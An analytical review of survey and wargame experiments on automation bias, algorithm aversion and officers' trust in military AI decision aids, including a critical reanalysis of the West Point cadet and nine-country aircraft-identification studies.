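# Survey and wargame experiments on how officials, officers and publics judge crises involving AI

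## What these experiments test and how they are built

In these survey and wargame experiments, researchers put people into an invented international crisis, give artificial intelligence (AI) a role in it, and record what the participants decide. The AI may recommend a course of action, operate a weapon, or serve the other side. Participants include legislators, military officers, cadets and members of the public. Researchers invent the crises because real ones are rare and hard to observe. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) gives the same reason for using games in political science.

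In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a scenario that they put to a group of technology and regional experts, in which China blockades Taiwan and an AI assistant proposes military options and explains their likely consequences. Suppose the assistant recommends sending US warships to escort merchant vessels through the blockade and rates the chance that China will fire on them as low. The president's advisers have an hour to decide. They could accept the estimate, assuming the assistant knows more than they do, or reject a sound estimate because they cannot see how the assistant reached it. If a Chinese patrol boat rammed one of the escorts, the advisers would not know whether its captain, a steering fault or an AI in China's chain of command had caused the collision. The pace of the assistant's updates could also rush them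 into an order they have not thought through, or keep them checking its work while China tightens the blockade.

### Three expectations

The experiments turn these worries into testable expectations. One is that people give a machine's advice the wrong weight. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, list reasons why officers might rely too heavily on AI: they are under pressure to decide fast, they are acutely aware of their own limits, and they have little technical knowledge of how such systems fail. As reasons to expect otherwise, they cite military training and officers' incentive to learn the proper use of tools on which their lives may one day depend. In a group, overconfidence in the system could also silence the people best placed to correct it, since an analyst may hesitate to contradict a machine that everyone else trusts.

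Another expectation is that AI changes how people interpret a rival's actions or an accident. Chivvis and Kavanagh draw on an older argument by the political scientist Robert Jervis that people tend to see the actions of others as more centralized, coordinated and intentional than they are. If American officials believe that an AI is making decisions for Beijing, they may assume that an aggressive move caused by a malfunction was what the AI was designed to do. But a machine's error could also give both governments an excuse to let an incident pass. A state might even hand decisions to a machine and announce it to show that it will not back down, and its rival would then have to judge whether the announcement was true.

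The remaining expectation is that the speed and novelty of machines could make people rash or hesitant. Military planners value AI for shortening the time between information and decision. But Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that the same systems give officials more material to weigh and authenticate, and that convincing fake videos could force a government to work out what has happened while its public is already demanding a response. Neither haste nor delay is necessarily a mistake. Hesitation may prevent a war or give the other side the initiative, so a study that finds people decide more slowly doesn't show that their decisions are worse.

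These expectations matter to theories of war because of the bargaining account in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two states that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100 to each, both give state A a 60 percent chance of winning it by war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A expects 50 from war (60 minus 10) and B expects 30 (40 minus 10), so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. In Fearon's account, rational leaders can still fail to settle, chiefly for two reasons: each side has private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or one side would have reason to break the deal later. He set aside leaders whose biases lead them to neglect the costs of war or to misunderstand how their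 own actions bring it about. Systematic errors in using AI would make such leaders relevant again. If A's leaders believe a faulty system that puts their chance of victory at 85 percent, they will accept nothing below 75, while B will concede no more than 70. No settlement is then possible, even though neither side has bluffed or distrusts the other's promises. Occasional mistakes of this sort would leave the theory more or less intact, but a regular tendency shared by every government that buys such systems would change its predictions.

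### Bias, aversion, calibration and escalation

A decision aid is a system or person that gives a decision-maker a recommendation they can accept or reject. Both the AI assistant in the blockade and a human analyst are decision aids. Armed forces already use AI decision aids, including the Maven Smart System, which US commanders have reportedly used in the war against Iran.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on decision aids in simulated flight and other settings, distinguishes two errors that automation bias leads to. An error of commission is following the machine's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. In the blockade, that would mean ordering the escorts because the assistant recommends it, although the embassy in Beijing has warned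 by cable that Chinese captains have orders to shoot. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the assistant gives no alert about submarines leaving port, and nobody opens the naval report that mentions them.

Errors of omission are harder to attribute to the machine than errors of commission, because people also overlook things when they work without one. Skitka therefore had 80 students perform simulated flight tasks and gave half of them an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events, and the experiment compared how often students with and without it missed those six. Errors of commission cannot be compared this way, because students without the monitor had no directives to follow.

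Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, used the term slightly differently, for the preference for a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that forecasts better. Studies of military decisions mostly concern people who overrule the machine, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did, by Kahn and colleagues' account, before it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A person can be free of both algorithm aversion and automation bias, relying on the aid as much as its quality warrants.

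That last condition is calibrated reliance, which means following advice as often as its real accuracy warrants. Following wrong advice once is weak evidence of bias, because even a well-calibrated officer will sometimes do it. Suppose that an aid answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 percent of cases, that an officer working alone does so in 60 percent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the aid is right about 73 percent of the time, so an officer with nothing else to go on should follow it. Experimenters therefore give participants a way to catch the aid's mistakes. Skitka told the students that the monitor could fail but that their other instruments were always accurate. Kahn and colleagues had participants tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and in all but the harder trials showed enough of the wings and tail to identify the aircraft by eye. Group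 averages can also mislead. If half the participants follow every recommendation and the other half follow none, the group may look well calibrated even though none of its members are.

Escalation is a move to a more violent or more dangerous level of conflict. *Back to the Brink*, a study of crisis management from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), adds that the change in one state's behaviour must cross a threshold in the eyes of at least one other party. By that definition, a state can escalate a crisis with an act it considers routine, which is one reason why misreading a rival's AI could matter so much. Experiments measure escalation in different ways. A survey may measure support for an air strike on a five-point scale, while a game may record whether any player uses a nuclear weapon. There is no fixed way to convert one measure into the other, so a larger number in one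 study than in another does not mean that AI was more dangerous there.

### Random assignment

An experiment, in the strict sense, compares groups formed at random. In an invented example, 300 officers each look at a radar track and correctly judge it to be a civilian airliner. A computer then randomly assigns them to three groups of 100. The first group reads that an AI system identifies the aircraft as hostile. The second reads the same wrong advice, in the same words, from a human analyst, and the third gets no advice. All 300 may then reconsider. In the AI group, 46 officers change their answer, compared with 30 in the analyst group and 10 in the group without advice.

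The switching rate is the share of people who change their first answer after receiving advice, here 46 percent for the AI and 30 percent for the analyst. The treatment is the feature that the researchers vary at random, here the source of the advice. The comparison group, or control group, is the group against which they measure the treatment's effect, and the choice of that group determines which question they can answer. The AI's recommendation moved an additional 36 percent of participants compared with officers who received no advice, which shows that bad advice from a machine can mislead people. The difference between the AI and the human adviser is 16 percentage points, and only this figure isolates the effect of the advice coming from a machine. Without a human adviser for comparison, researchers could not distinguish automation bias from ordinary deference to advice.

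Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference in switching to the adviser. If the officers had chosen their own adviser, those who picked the AI might have been younger, less experienced or fonder of technology, and any of these could explain why they switched more. Assigning them at random spreads such differences evenly across the groups, apart from chance imbalances. Those imbalances shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can estimate their size. With 100 officers in each group, the 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly lie between 3 and 29 points.

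Making the AI's advice correct in half of the cases would also help. The researchers could then see whether officers follow it more readily only when it is right or regardless of whether it is right. The first result would suggest that officers can tell good advice from bad.

### The designs

Researchers have built such comparisons in several ways, and have also run some exercises with no comparison. The list runs roughly from the most controlled design to the most lifelike.

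- In an identification task, participants classify something, such as an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then receive advice and may change their answer.
- A trust survey asks officers or security professionals which AI systems they would trust or support, sometimes as a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a described system at once and estimates the effect of each.
- A scenario survey gives each respondent a vignette, a short written crisis in which researchers change one or more details at random, and asks how the country should respond.
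- A randomized simulation or wargame has people play decision-makers through a developing crisis, while chance decides which of them face or command AI.
- An expert-and-model comparison puts human specialists and large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, through the same game and compares their choices.
- A policy exercise, often called a table-top exercise, gathers officials or specialists to talk through a scenario, usually without random assignment or a comparison group.

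Any design that randomly assigns respondents different versions of a text or task counts as a survey experiment. Wargames vary more. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, said in an interview with the institution that wargames have human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. A wargame is an experiment only if it also uses random assignment.

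Designers of these games acknowledge a trade-off between control and realism. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a game about three imaginary countries, designed to be run hundreds of times under the same rules. According to the paper, such an experiment needs random assignment, exact repetition, one change at a time, a full record of what players do, and options that do not steer players towards the expected result. A vignette meets most of these requirements easily, but a respondent who spends only a few minutes reading it may miss the detail that the comparison depends on, and feels little of the pressure of a crisis. A traditional seminar game creates more pressure, but umpires decide what happens after each move, and organizers seldom run the same game twice from the same starting point. SIGNAL falls between the two, with players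 facing each other over many turns on a map of coloured hexagons that has little battlefield realism.

Games also need more participants when officers decide in teams, because each team makes only one decision. The 200 officers who received advice in the radar example would form 40 teams of five, 20 with each adviser, and the margin of error around the same 16-point difference would grow from about 13 points to about 30. A wargame can therefore miss an effect that a survey of the same people would detect. However, it may have greater external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, systems, outcomes and settings other than those studied.

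External validity also depends on who takes part. In *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021) reserve the word "elite" for core decision-makers, meaning people in top positions who have the highest authority in their branch and real influence over events. These include presidents, prime ministers, legislators, ambassadors and military representatives in defence ministries. Since heads of government rarely answer surveys, Dietrich and colleagues accept cabinet members, presidential advisers, diplomats and high-ranking officers as stand-ins. Research on AI in crises uses the word more broadly. Its elite samples include ministers, legislators and senior officers where researchers can reach them, but also mid-career officers, intelligence analysts and cadets, who are only training for such positions. Kahn and colleagues defend their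 use of cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point by arguing that the Army draws its leaders heavily from the academy's graduates and that cadets have already had military and AI training. The cadets in that study were on average under 23 years old. Researchers disagree about how closely the choices of people so far from office, or of the general public, match those of the officials who would make decisions in a real crisis.

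## Identification tasks that measure reliance on AI advice

In an identification task, such as judging whether the aircraft in a picture has tapered wings, researchers know the right answer, so they can tell when a participant followed bad advice and when one rejected good advice. They can't do this when the question is open to argument, like whether a president should send escorts through a blockade.

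The method comes from laboratory studies of cockpits and hospitals. In 1999, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a simulated-flight experiment with 80 students. Students with an automated monitor missed more of the six unannounced events than students who had only their instruments. Political scientists later borrowed the definition of automation bias from a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt in a medical informatics journal.

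### The aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, objected that the existing evidence came mostly from small American samples and rarely from military tasks. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, they gave a military task to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. The percentages below come from the 2023 preprint. The abstract of the version published in *International Studies Quarterly* (Horowitz and Kahn 2024) reports the same sample and pattern of results.

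Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Everyone began with five untimed practice rounds, with clear pictures and immediate feedback. In the ten trials that followed, five easier and five harder, they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft. In the harder trials, one of the features could be hidden completely, so nobody could confirm the answer by eye.

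After each first answer, a "team member" offered an identification. The survey software randomized whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the job or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right or wrong, for eight combinations in all. The participant then saw the first answer again and could keep or change it. In a ninth condition, the control, participants read that the team could not get through, and their first answer was final.

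People switched in 23 percent of the trials in which they received advice. They switched between three and four percentage points more often on the harder trials, and less than two points more often when the adviser had a record of extensive testing. The human analyst persuaded more people than the AI did when both were well tested, but fewer when both were barely tested. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public may prefer a partly developed algorithm to a partly trained analyst.

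One regression in the preprint finds that AI advice raised the switching rate by 4.5 points, but this is poor evidence that people favoured AI advisers over human ones. The regression covers 90,160 trials, including 10,002 control trials in which nobody could switch. If the regression counts these as refusals, they lower the average switching rate of the non-AI trials. Suppose people had followed AI and human advisers at the same rate, 23 percent. Adding 10,002 forced refusals to the 40,255 trials with human advice would lower the non-AI average to about 18.4 percent, creating a gap of 4.6 points.

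### The AI-background curve

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in who switches answers. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to fall in between. The second prediction draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that beginners often overestimate their grasp of a subject.

To test this, they built an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1. Familiarity with AI (having heard or read about it, or worked with it) and experience of it (programming, using AI products and recognizing them as such) each made up two fifths of the index. Knowledge, measured by two quiz questions, made up only one fifth because the quiz was so hard. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both questions fully right.

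In their statistical model, the chance that a person switches after AI advice is 20 percent at the bottom of the index, rises to 25 percent and falls to 16 percent at the top. Each component gives a similar hump when entered alone:

| Component | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
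| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Plenty of data supports the rise on the left of the curve, but much less supports the fall on the right. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, and the preprint's summary table gives 0.86 as the highest score. Recalculating from the model's coefficients gives 16 percent only at a score of 1. At 0.86 the result is about 19 percent, which is almost where the curve began. So the curve's most striking number, the low rate among experts, seems to describe people who were not in the sample.

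The position of the peak is also uncertain. In the unadjusted averages it lies near the middle of the sample, at a score of roughly 0.2, while the coefficients place it at about 0.42. A model with a squared term produces a symmetrical curve (on its own scale) whatever the true shape, and this one leaves out a third of the AI trials, apparently because many respondents had not answered the questions on politics or on trust in AI. The results still support a modest curve, in which people with some background in AI changed their answers about five points more often than people with none, and the tendency did not keep growing with further knowledge.

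People's confidence in their own judgment made a difference of similar size. Those who got every practice round wrong later switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. The best performers also responded more to how well the AI had been tested, switching about 20 percent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 percent for a barely tested one. With a well-tested human analyst, people switched about 24 percent of the time, regardless of their practice score.

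### Why switching alone is not automation bias

The curve's vertical axis shows switching, which is different from the automation bias named in the article's title. A participant's first answer can be right or wrong, and so can the advice, which gives four situations. Switching is an error of commission when the first answer is right and the advice wrong, but it is the intended use of a decision aid when the first answer is wrong and the advice right. In the other two situations, the adviser agrees with the participant. The switching rate combines all four, so it also counts participants who changed their answer after the adviser agreed with it.

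On their own, participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, on a task where guessing gives 50 percent. Someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by taking advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so a high switching rate in this group may show that people knew the limits of their own ability.

The software made the advice wrong half of the time, however the adviser was described, so the advice was no more accurate than chance. Reliance calibrated to that accuracy would have meant ignoring it. But participants could not learn this, because the feedback stopped after the practice rounds. They had only the adviser's description to go on, so giving weight to a good description is hardly a bias.

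The lack of a track record could also lead the task to understate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A ten-trial survey can't reproduce the experience of an officer who has watched a system get things right for six months.

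Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also lacks a baseline for how often people change their minds without advice. Some do so simply because they get a second look, as ten of the hundred unadvised officers did in the invented radar example. The control condition could have measured this, but it gave participants no second look. The results therefore allow a comparison between advisers, but not an estimate of how much switching any of them caused.

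A more basic ambiguity is that the recorded answers don't show why a participant followed the AI. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) separates a weak form of the bias, in which users follow a system without consulting contrary evidence that is within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A participant who correctly calls an aircraft friendly and then changes to "enemy" on the AI's advice might have seen the friendly tail and overruled it, which would be the strong form, or might equally have guessed the first time.

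Medical researchers have encountered the same problem with agreement rates. Campagner et al. (2026) examined how clinicians used AI in four areas, including X-rays and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The clinicians and the AI agreed in up to 81 percent of cases, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between areas. In the MRI cases, the clinicians were attached to their own first judgments, which undercut any help the AI might have given.

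Horowitz and Kahn come closer to measuring good use of AI advice in their appendix. Among the switches that either corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one, they calculated the share that were corrections. For people who had done badly during practice, that share rose from about 50 percent at low levels of AI background to nearly 70 percent at high levels. People who were guessing and always followed the advice would score roughly 50 percent, so this is better evidence than the curve that a background in AI goes with better use of it. The people with more background may simply have read the instructions more carefully.

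### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to West Point cadets, recruited through an introductory international relations course that every cadet must take. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course total, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 respondents in the 2022 data, from all nine countries, who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

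The researchers tested opposing predictions about automation bias, that cadets would be more prone to it than civilians and that they would be less prone. They also predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than civilians.

The paper reports two sets of switching rates that do not match. Its descriptive tables show the public switching in 23 percent of advised trials and the cadets in 14 percent. The passage comparing the treatments gives rates about half as large, 11.6 and 6.5 percent, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. Including the control trials would not account for it, because that would lower the 23 percent only to about 20. Perhaps the tables count every change of answer, while the passage counts only changes towards the advice. If so, about half of the public's changes were not towards the advice, which would suggest a lot of careless clicking.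 The comparisons that follow use the lower set, because only those rates are broken down by adviser.

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was barely tested, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Their switching rates did not differ significantly between AI advisers (6.5 percent) and human advisers (6.1 percent). Among the young, university-educated public, neither the amount of testing nor the type of adviser made a significant difference. They switched in 11.7 percent of trials with well-tested advisers and 11.4 percent with barely tested ones, and in 12.1 percent with AI advisers and 11.1 percent with human ones.

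Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets give a system the confidence its testing justifies. Their reading is fair but limited. A person with no other information should prefer the adviser with the better record, and the cadets did while the public didn't. But the record was fictional, and well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. Finding out whether the cadets could catch bad advice requires looking at the trials in which the advice was wrong.

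### Which trials to count

Kahn and colleagues limited that analysis to the easier trials with AI advice, in which a careful participant could check the aircraft against the guide. They report that the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of trials (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9 percent (20 of 516). Rates of algorithm aversion, the rejection of right advice, were 45.1 percent for the public and 44.4 percent for the cadets.

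The 1,592 trials in the first pair include some in which the AI was right, so the pair doesn't show that civilians resist mistaken AI advice 91 percent of the time. Each participant had five easier trials, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so 702 people should produce about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong. For 236 cadets, the expected number is about 524. The reported totals are almost exactly these, so they must include the trials in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice.

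Counting only the trials with wrong advice, about half of each total, doubles both error rates, to 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues' regression on 870 trials, all with wrong AI advice, gives similar rates. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, it predicts errors in 18.2 percent of trials for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets.

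Even this denominator is too generous. In some of those trials the participant's first answer was already wrong, and the AI merely agreed. Such a person cannot switch to the wrong answer, and the coding scheme files anyone who stays put under "correct reject", although both human and machine have just misidentified an aircraft. The trials that really test resistance are those in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer. The descriptive tables give accuracy only for the practice rounds, 52 percent for the public and 77 percent for cadets. If first answers in the easier trials were about as accurate, the comparison looks like this:

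| Share of trials in which people changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Of all easier trials with AI advice (as reported) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Of those in which the advice was wrong (calculated) | 18% (of about 796) | 8% (of about 258) |
| Of those in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer (calculated, assuming practice accuracy) | 35% (of about 414) | 10% (of about 199) |

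Every row has the same numerator, but the denominator depends on the question, so the rate at which civilians gave in to a mistaken AI can be one trial in eleven or one in three. The last row is a rough estimate, since timed and partly obscured pictures are harder than practice pictures. But it matches what most people mean by automation bias, and it shows the widest gap between civilians and cadets.

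The aversion figures suffer more from the same problem. If the AI was right in about 796 of the public's trials, 718 rejections would mean that people turned down correct advice 90 percent of the time. For cadets, it would be 229 of about 258, or 89 percent. These rates are implausibly high. The count probably includes everyone who answered correctly at first, received matching advice from the AI, and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to match it, so a cadet whose first answer already matches the AI's counts as not following it. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in the first answer, but they do not mention initial agreement as one of those reasons.

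Once people who already agreed with the AI are excluded, the same assumption about accuracy implies that the AI offered a correction to a wrong answer in about 382 of the public's trials and 59 of the cadets'. The public accepted it in about 78 and the cadets in about 29, so civilians rejected useful corrections roughly 80 percent of the time and cadets roughly half the time. These estimates could easily be off by ten or twenty percentage points, particularly for the cadets, where a handful of trials would change the result. They still undermine the paper's conclusions that aversion was equally common in the two groups and that it was far more common than automation bias in both. The prediction that cadets would be less averse may have been right.

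None of this undermines the main result, that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but the evidence for it is somewhat weaker than the headline test suggests. That test rests on 20 errors by cadets and treats every trial as independent, although each person contributed several. The difference is still statistically significant in the regression, which accounts for repeated answers by the same person. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1 percent of the time. The plausible range for the rate of following wrong advice is 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

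### Does training explain the gap?

Kahn and colleagues write that West Point's training appears to make appropriate use of AI more likely, and add that they cannot prove it. Their conclusion is bolder, and holds that militaries with extensive training can decrease the risk of automation bias. By the time the study reached the press, the caution had mostly gone. Defense One (2026) described the academy's special academic focus on humans and machines in 2024–25, reported that this and other efforts "seemed to work", and gave the lower error rate as evidence. (It also described the error as trusting a mistaken chatbot. The adviser in the experiment was a one-line message with no conversation attached.)

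The trouble is that nobody assigned training at random. The study compares two existing groups, and they differ in many ways besides training.

One difference between the surveys is timing. They were three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much either. The first point covers people's ability to tell aircraft apart, but not what the words "AI algorithm" meant to them in 2022 and in 2025. The second fits poorly with their explanation elsewhere in the paper, where they attribute some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background to the spread of AI tools since the first survey.

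The difference in nationality is another problem. All the cadets were training for the American army, while the public sample came from nine countries. The regression does not adjust for country. A comparison with young American students surveyed in the same month would have removed both problems.

The cadets were also volunteers (fewer than half of those invited took part), and West Point had selected all of them long before teaching them about AI. Sex probably matters less. The cadets were 72 percent male and the public sample 43 percent, but in the nine-country data women switched after AI advice only about 3.5 percentage points more often than otherwise similar men. The 29-point difference in the share of men would therefore account for about one point of switching.

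Skill at the task is harder to rule out as an explanation. Cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance, although the pictures were clear and there was no time limit. Many of the civilians either did not understand the task or were not trying. People who can see that the tail belongs to a friendly aircraft have a reason to ignore an AI that labels it hostile, even without any education in AI.

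The gap remains after the regression adjusts for the practice score, but five rounds are a very poor measure of skill. If every member of the public had answered each of the five rounds by tossing a coin, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.22. The actual figure was 0.25, so most of the variation in the public's practice scores was luck. Adjusting for such a noisy measure removes only part of the influence of skill, and the rest is included in the estimated effect of being a cadet.

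The regression results count against the idea that learning about AI protected cadets from errors. Cadets scored much higher than the public on the AI-background index (0.41 against 0.25) and nearly twice as high on AI knowledge. If this learning protected them, people with higher scores should have made fewer errors, but there was no measurable effect. The coefficient on AI background is close to zero, and the gap between cadets and civilians persists with background held constant. Training could still explain the gap, because a straight-line term would miss the hump-shaped curve, or because military training may work through something the index doesn't capture, such as habits of checking. Another possible explanation is that cadets were more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than people. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

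An academy that teaches AI to every cadet could easily run a direct test by randomly assigning cadets to take the course in autumn or spring and running the aircraft task in between. Simpler interventions may be worth testing first. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that such warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. If a few sentences of warning could bring civilians close to the cadets' error rate, they would achieve the same effect more cheaply than four years at West Point.

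### Other evidence from military participants

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but that claim is too broad. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, took up decision aids for military and time-critical work well before political scientists did. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2004 paper by Cummings on automation bias in time-critical decision aids, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2023 article in *Military Psychology* by Frame and colleagues on how such aids affect the planning of routes for gathering intelligence. The West Point study is distinctive because it combines future officers, advice that is right or wrong at random, a human adviser for contrast, and civilians who did the same task. A claim to be first with that combination is easier to accept.

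The aircraft task also could not measure errors of omission, one of the two kinds of automation bias, because advice arrived in every trial except the controls. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The students in Skitka's experiment made such errors a quarter of a century ago, but it is not yet known whether cadets would do better at a monitoring task.

People in a more lifelike setting may not take in the advice at all. The Australian Army Research Centre published a study that placed participants in realistic simulations with choices about lethal force. Its findings suggest that people exposed to an aid's data may not always consider it, although most researchers assume they will give it at least some consideration. The advice is harder to ignore in a survey that displays it, repeats the participant's first answer and requires a final one.

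The largest military sample so far points towards aversion to AI advice. *Black Box Warfare*, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting aid and tested how it affected decisions in combat scenarios. According to the abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. They also found that features explaining the system's recommendations reduced this aversion.

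*Black Box Warfare* (2026) and the West Point study can both be right because they use "aversion" differently. A commenter on Schneier's post who summarized the article notes that both Israeli experiments compared the AI with human analysts, and that participants' preference for analysts weakened once they could see the data behind a recommendation. Aversion in that sense means giving a machine's advice less weight than a person's. West Point's cadets did not do this when identifying aircraft, but they faced no consequences for wrong answers and were not asked to approve a strike.

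## What officers and security professionals say they would trust

Participants in the aircraft task learned only two things about an adviser: whether it was a machine or a person, and how thoroughly it had been tested. An officer deciding whether to rely on a real system would also want to know how often it makes mistakes, whether a person can stop it, and who is accountable for the results. Testing every combination of these features on a separate group would take thousands of groups. A conjoint experiment avoids this by varying all the features at once and having each participant rate several descriptions.

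*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used this method on officers from whom the US military will draw its generals and admirals. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed students at the US Army War College, where he teaches, and at the Naval War College. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. They read about a large war against an enemy of roughly equal strength, in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology.

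The survey software then set nine features of the technology at random. Four described the machine: its platform (ground, air or space), its purpose (strikes, or non-lethal jobs such as collecting intelligence), its precision and its autonomy. Three described the results: civilian casualties, soldiers saved and the contribution to the mission. The other two were the rules governing the technology and another country that had adopted it. Each officer rated nine such descriptions from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

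### Reading an average marginal component effect

The basic result of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the change in the average rating when one feature moves from a baseline to another level, averaged over the combinations of all the other features. For example, the rated descriptions can be sorted into three groups by whether precision was moderate, substantial or maximum. Because the software drew the other eight features independently, each group has about the same mix of strikes, casualties and rules. Average trust was 0.59 in the moderate group and 0.70 in the maximum group, so the AMCE of maximum precision is 0.11.

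Lushenko's outcome is a rating, so the AMCE of 0.11 means that the average rating rose by 0.44 of a step. About 44 officers in a hundred could have moved up one step, or about 15 could have moved up three. Lushenko describes the AMCE as a change in the probability that servicemembers trust AI, but that reading suits a yes-or-no outcome. The 0.11 does not mean that eleven more officers in every hundred came to trust the system.

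These are the main effects, each measured against the baseline he chose:

| Feature | Comparison | Effect on trust (0–1) | In steps on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Highest level, against 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Precision | Maximum, against moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Autonomy | Full, against mixed human and machine control | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Regulation | International, against none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
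| Purpose | Intelligence collection, against strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| Mission | High contribution, against medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| Platform | Ground or space, against air | No clear effect | |
| Other adopters | Five countries, against Saudi Arabia | No clear effect | |

The size of each effect depends on the range of levels in the survey, so the results don't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about precision. Civilian casualties ranged from almost none to at least the hundreds, while precision never fell below moderate. The ranking might have been different if the worst outcome had been 20 casualties or if some systems had been very inaccurate.

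An average effect near zero can also result from strong reactions in opposite directions. Lushenko had expected officers to trust a system more if an adversary used it too. On average, their trust did not clearly depend on which country had adopted the system. But some officers wrote that they felt less confident when an adversary had it, and one reasoned that China might also have developed ways to counter it. If others felt pressure to keep up with China, the two reactions would cancel out.

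The AMCE also averages over implausible combinations, such as a communications relay that causes hundreds of civilian casualties. Lushenko argues that random combinations resemble the uncertainty of military planning. The comparison is strained, because lacking information is different from reading precise figures that make no sense together. The results were easier to interpret where he looked at features jointly. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12 when the system carried out strikes, somewhat more than its average effect. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with mixed control, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible.

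### How sceptical the officers were

In his earlier account of the survey, the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* (2024), Lushenko reported nearly one hundred high-quality responses and more than 800 ratings. At nine ratings each, that makes at least 89 officers. Several ratings per person make the estimates more precise, but they still reflect the views of only about 90 people. In 2024 he called the officers a convenience sample that did not represent the US military, while in the 2026 article he calls them representative of the senior officers attending the two colleges. Whether they are would depend on which students chose to answer.

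The officers probably did not deliberate for long. Lushenko treated a completion time of one to ten minutes as a sign of attentiveness. To check for consistency, he showed an extra scenario both before and after the nine, so an officer within those limits averaged less than a minute on each of the eleven. Answers to the repeated scenario agreed 87 percent of the time, which is respectable, but about one in eight changed within minutes.

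The officers in Lushenko's study seem better described as conditionally trusting of AI than as sceptical, although Lushenko concludes that they remain sceptical. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But on a scale with a midpoint of 0.5, even fully autonomous systems received an average rating of 0.59, as did systems with only moderate precision. Among the averages he discusses, only the one for the highest level of civilian casualties, 0.47, falls below the midpoint.

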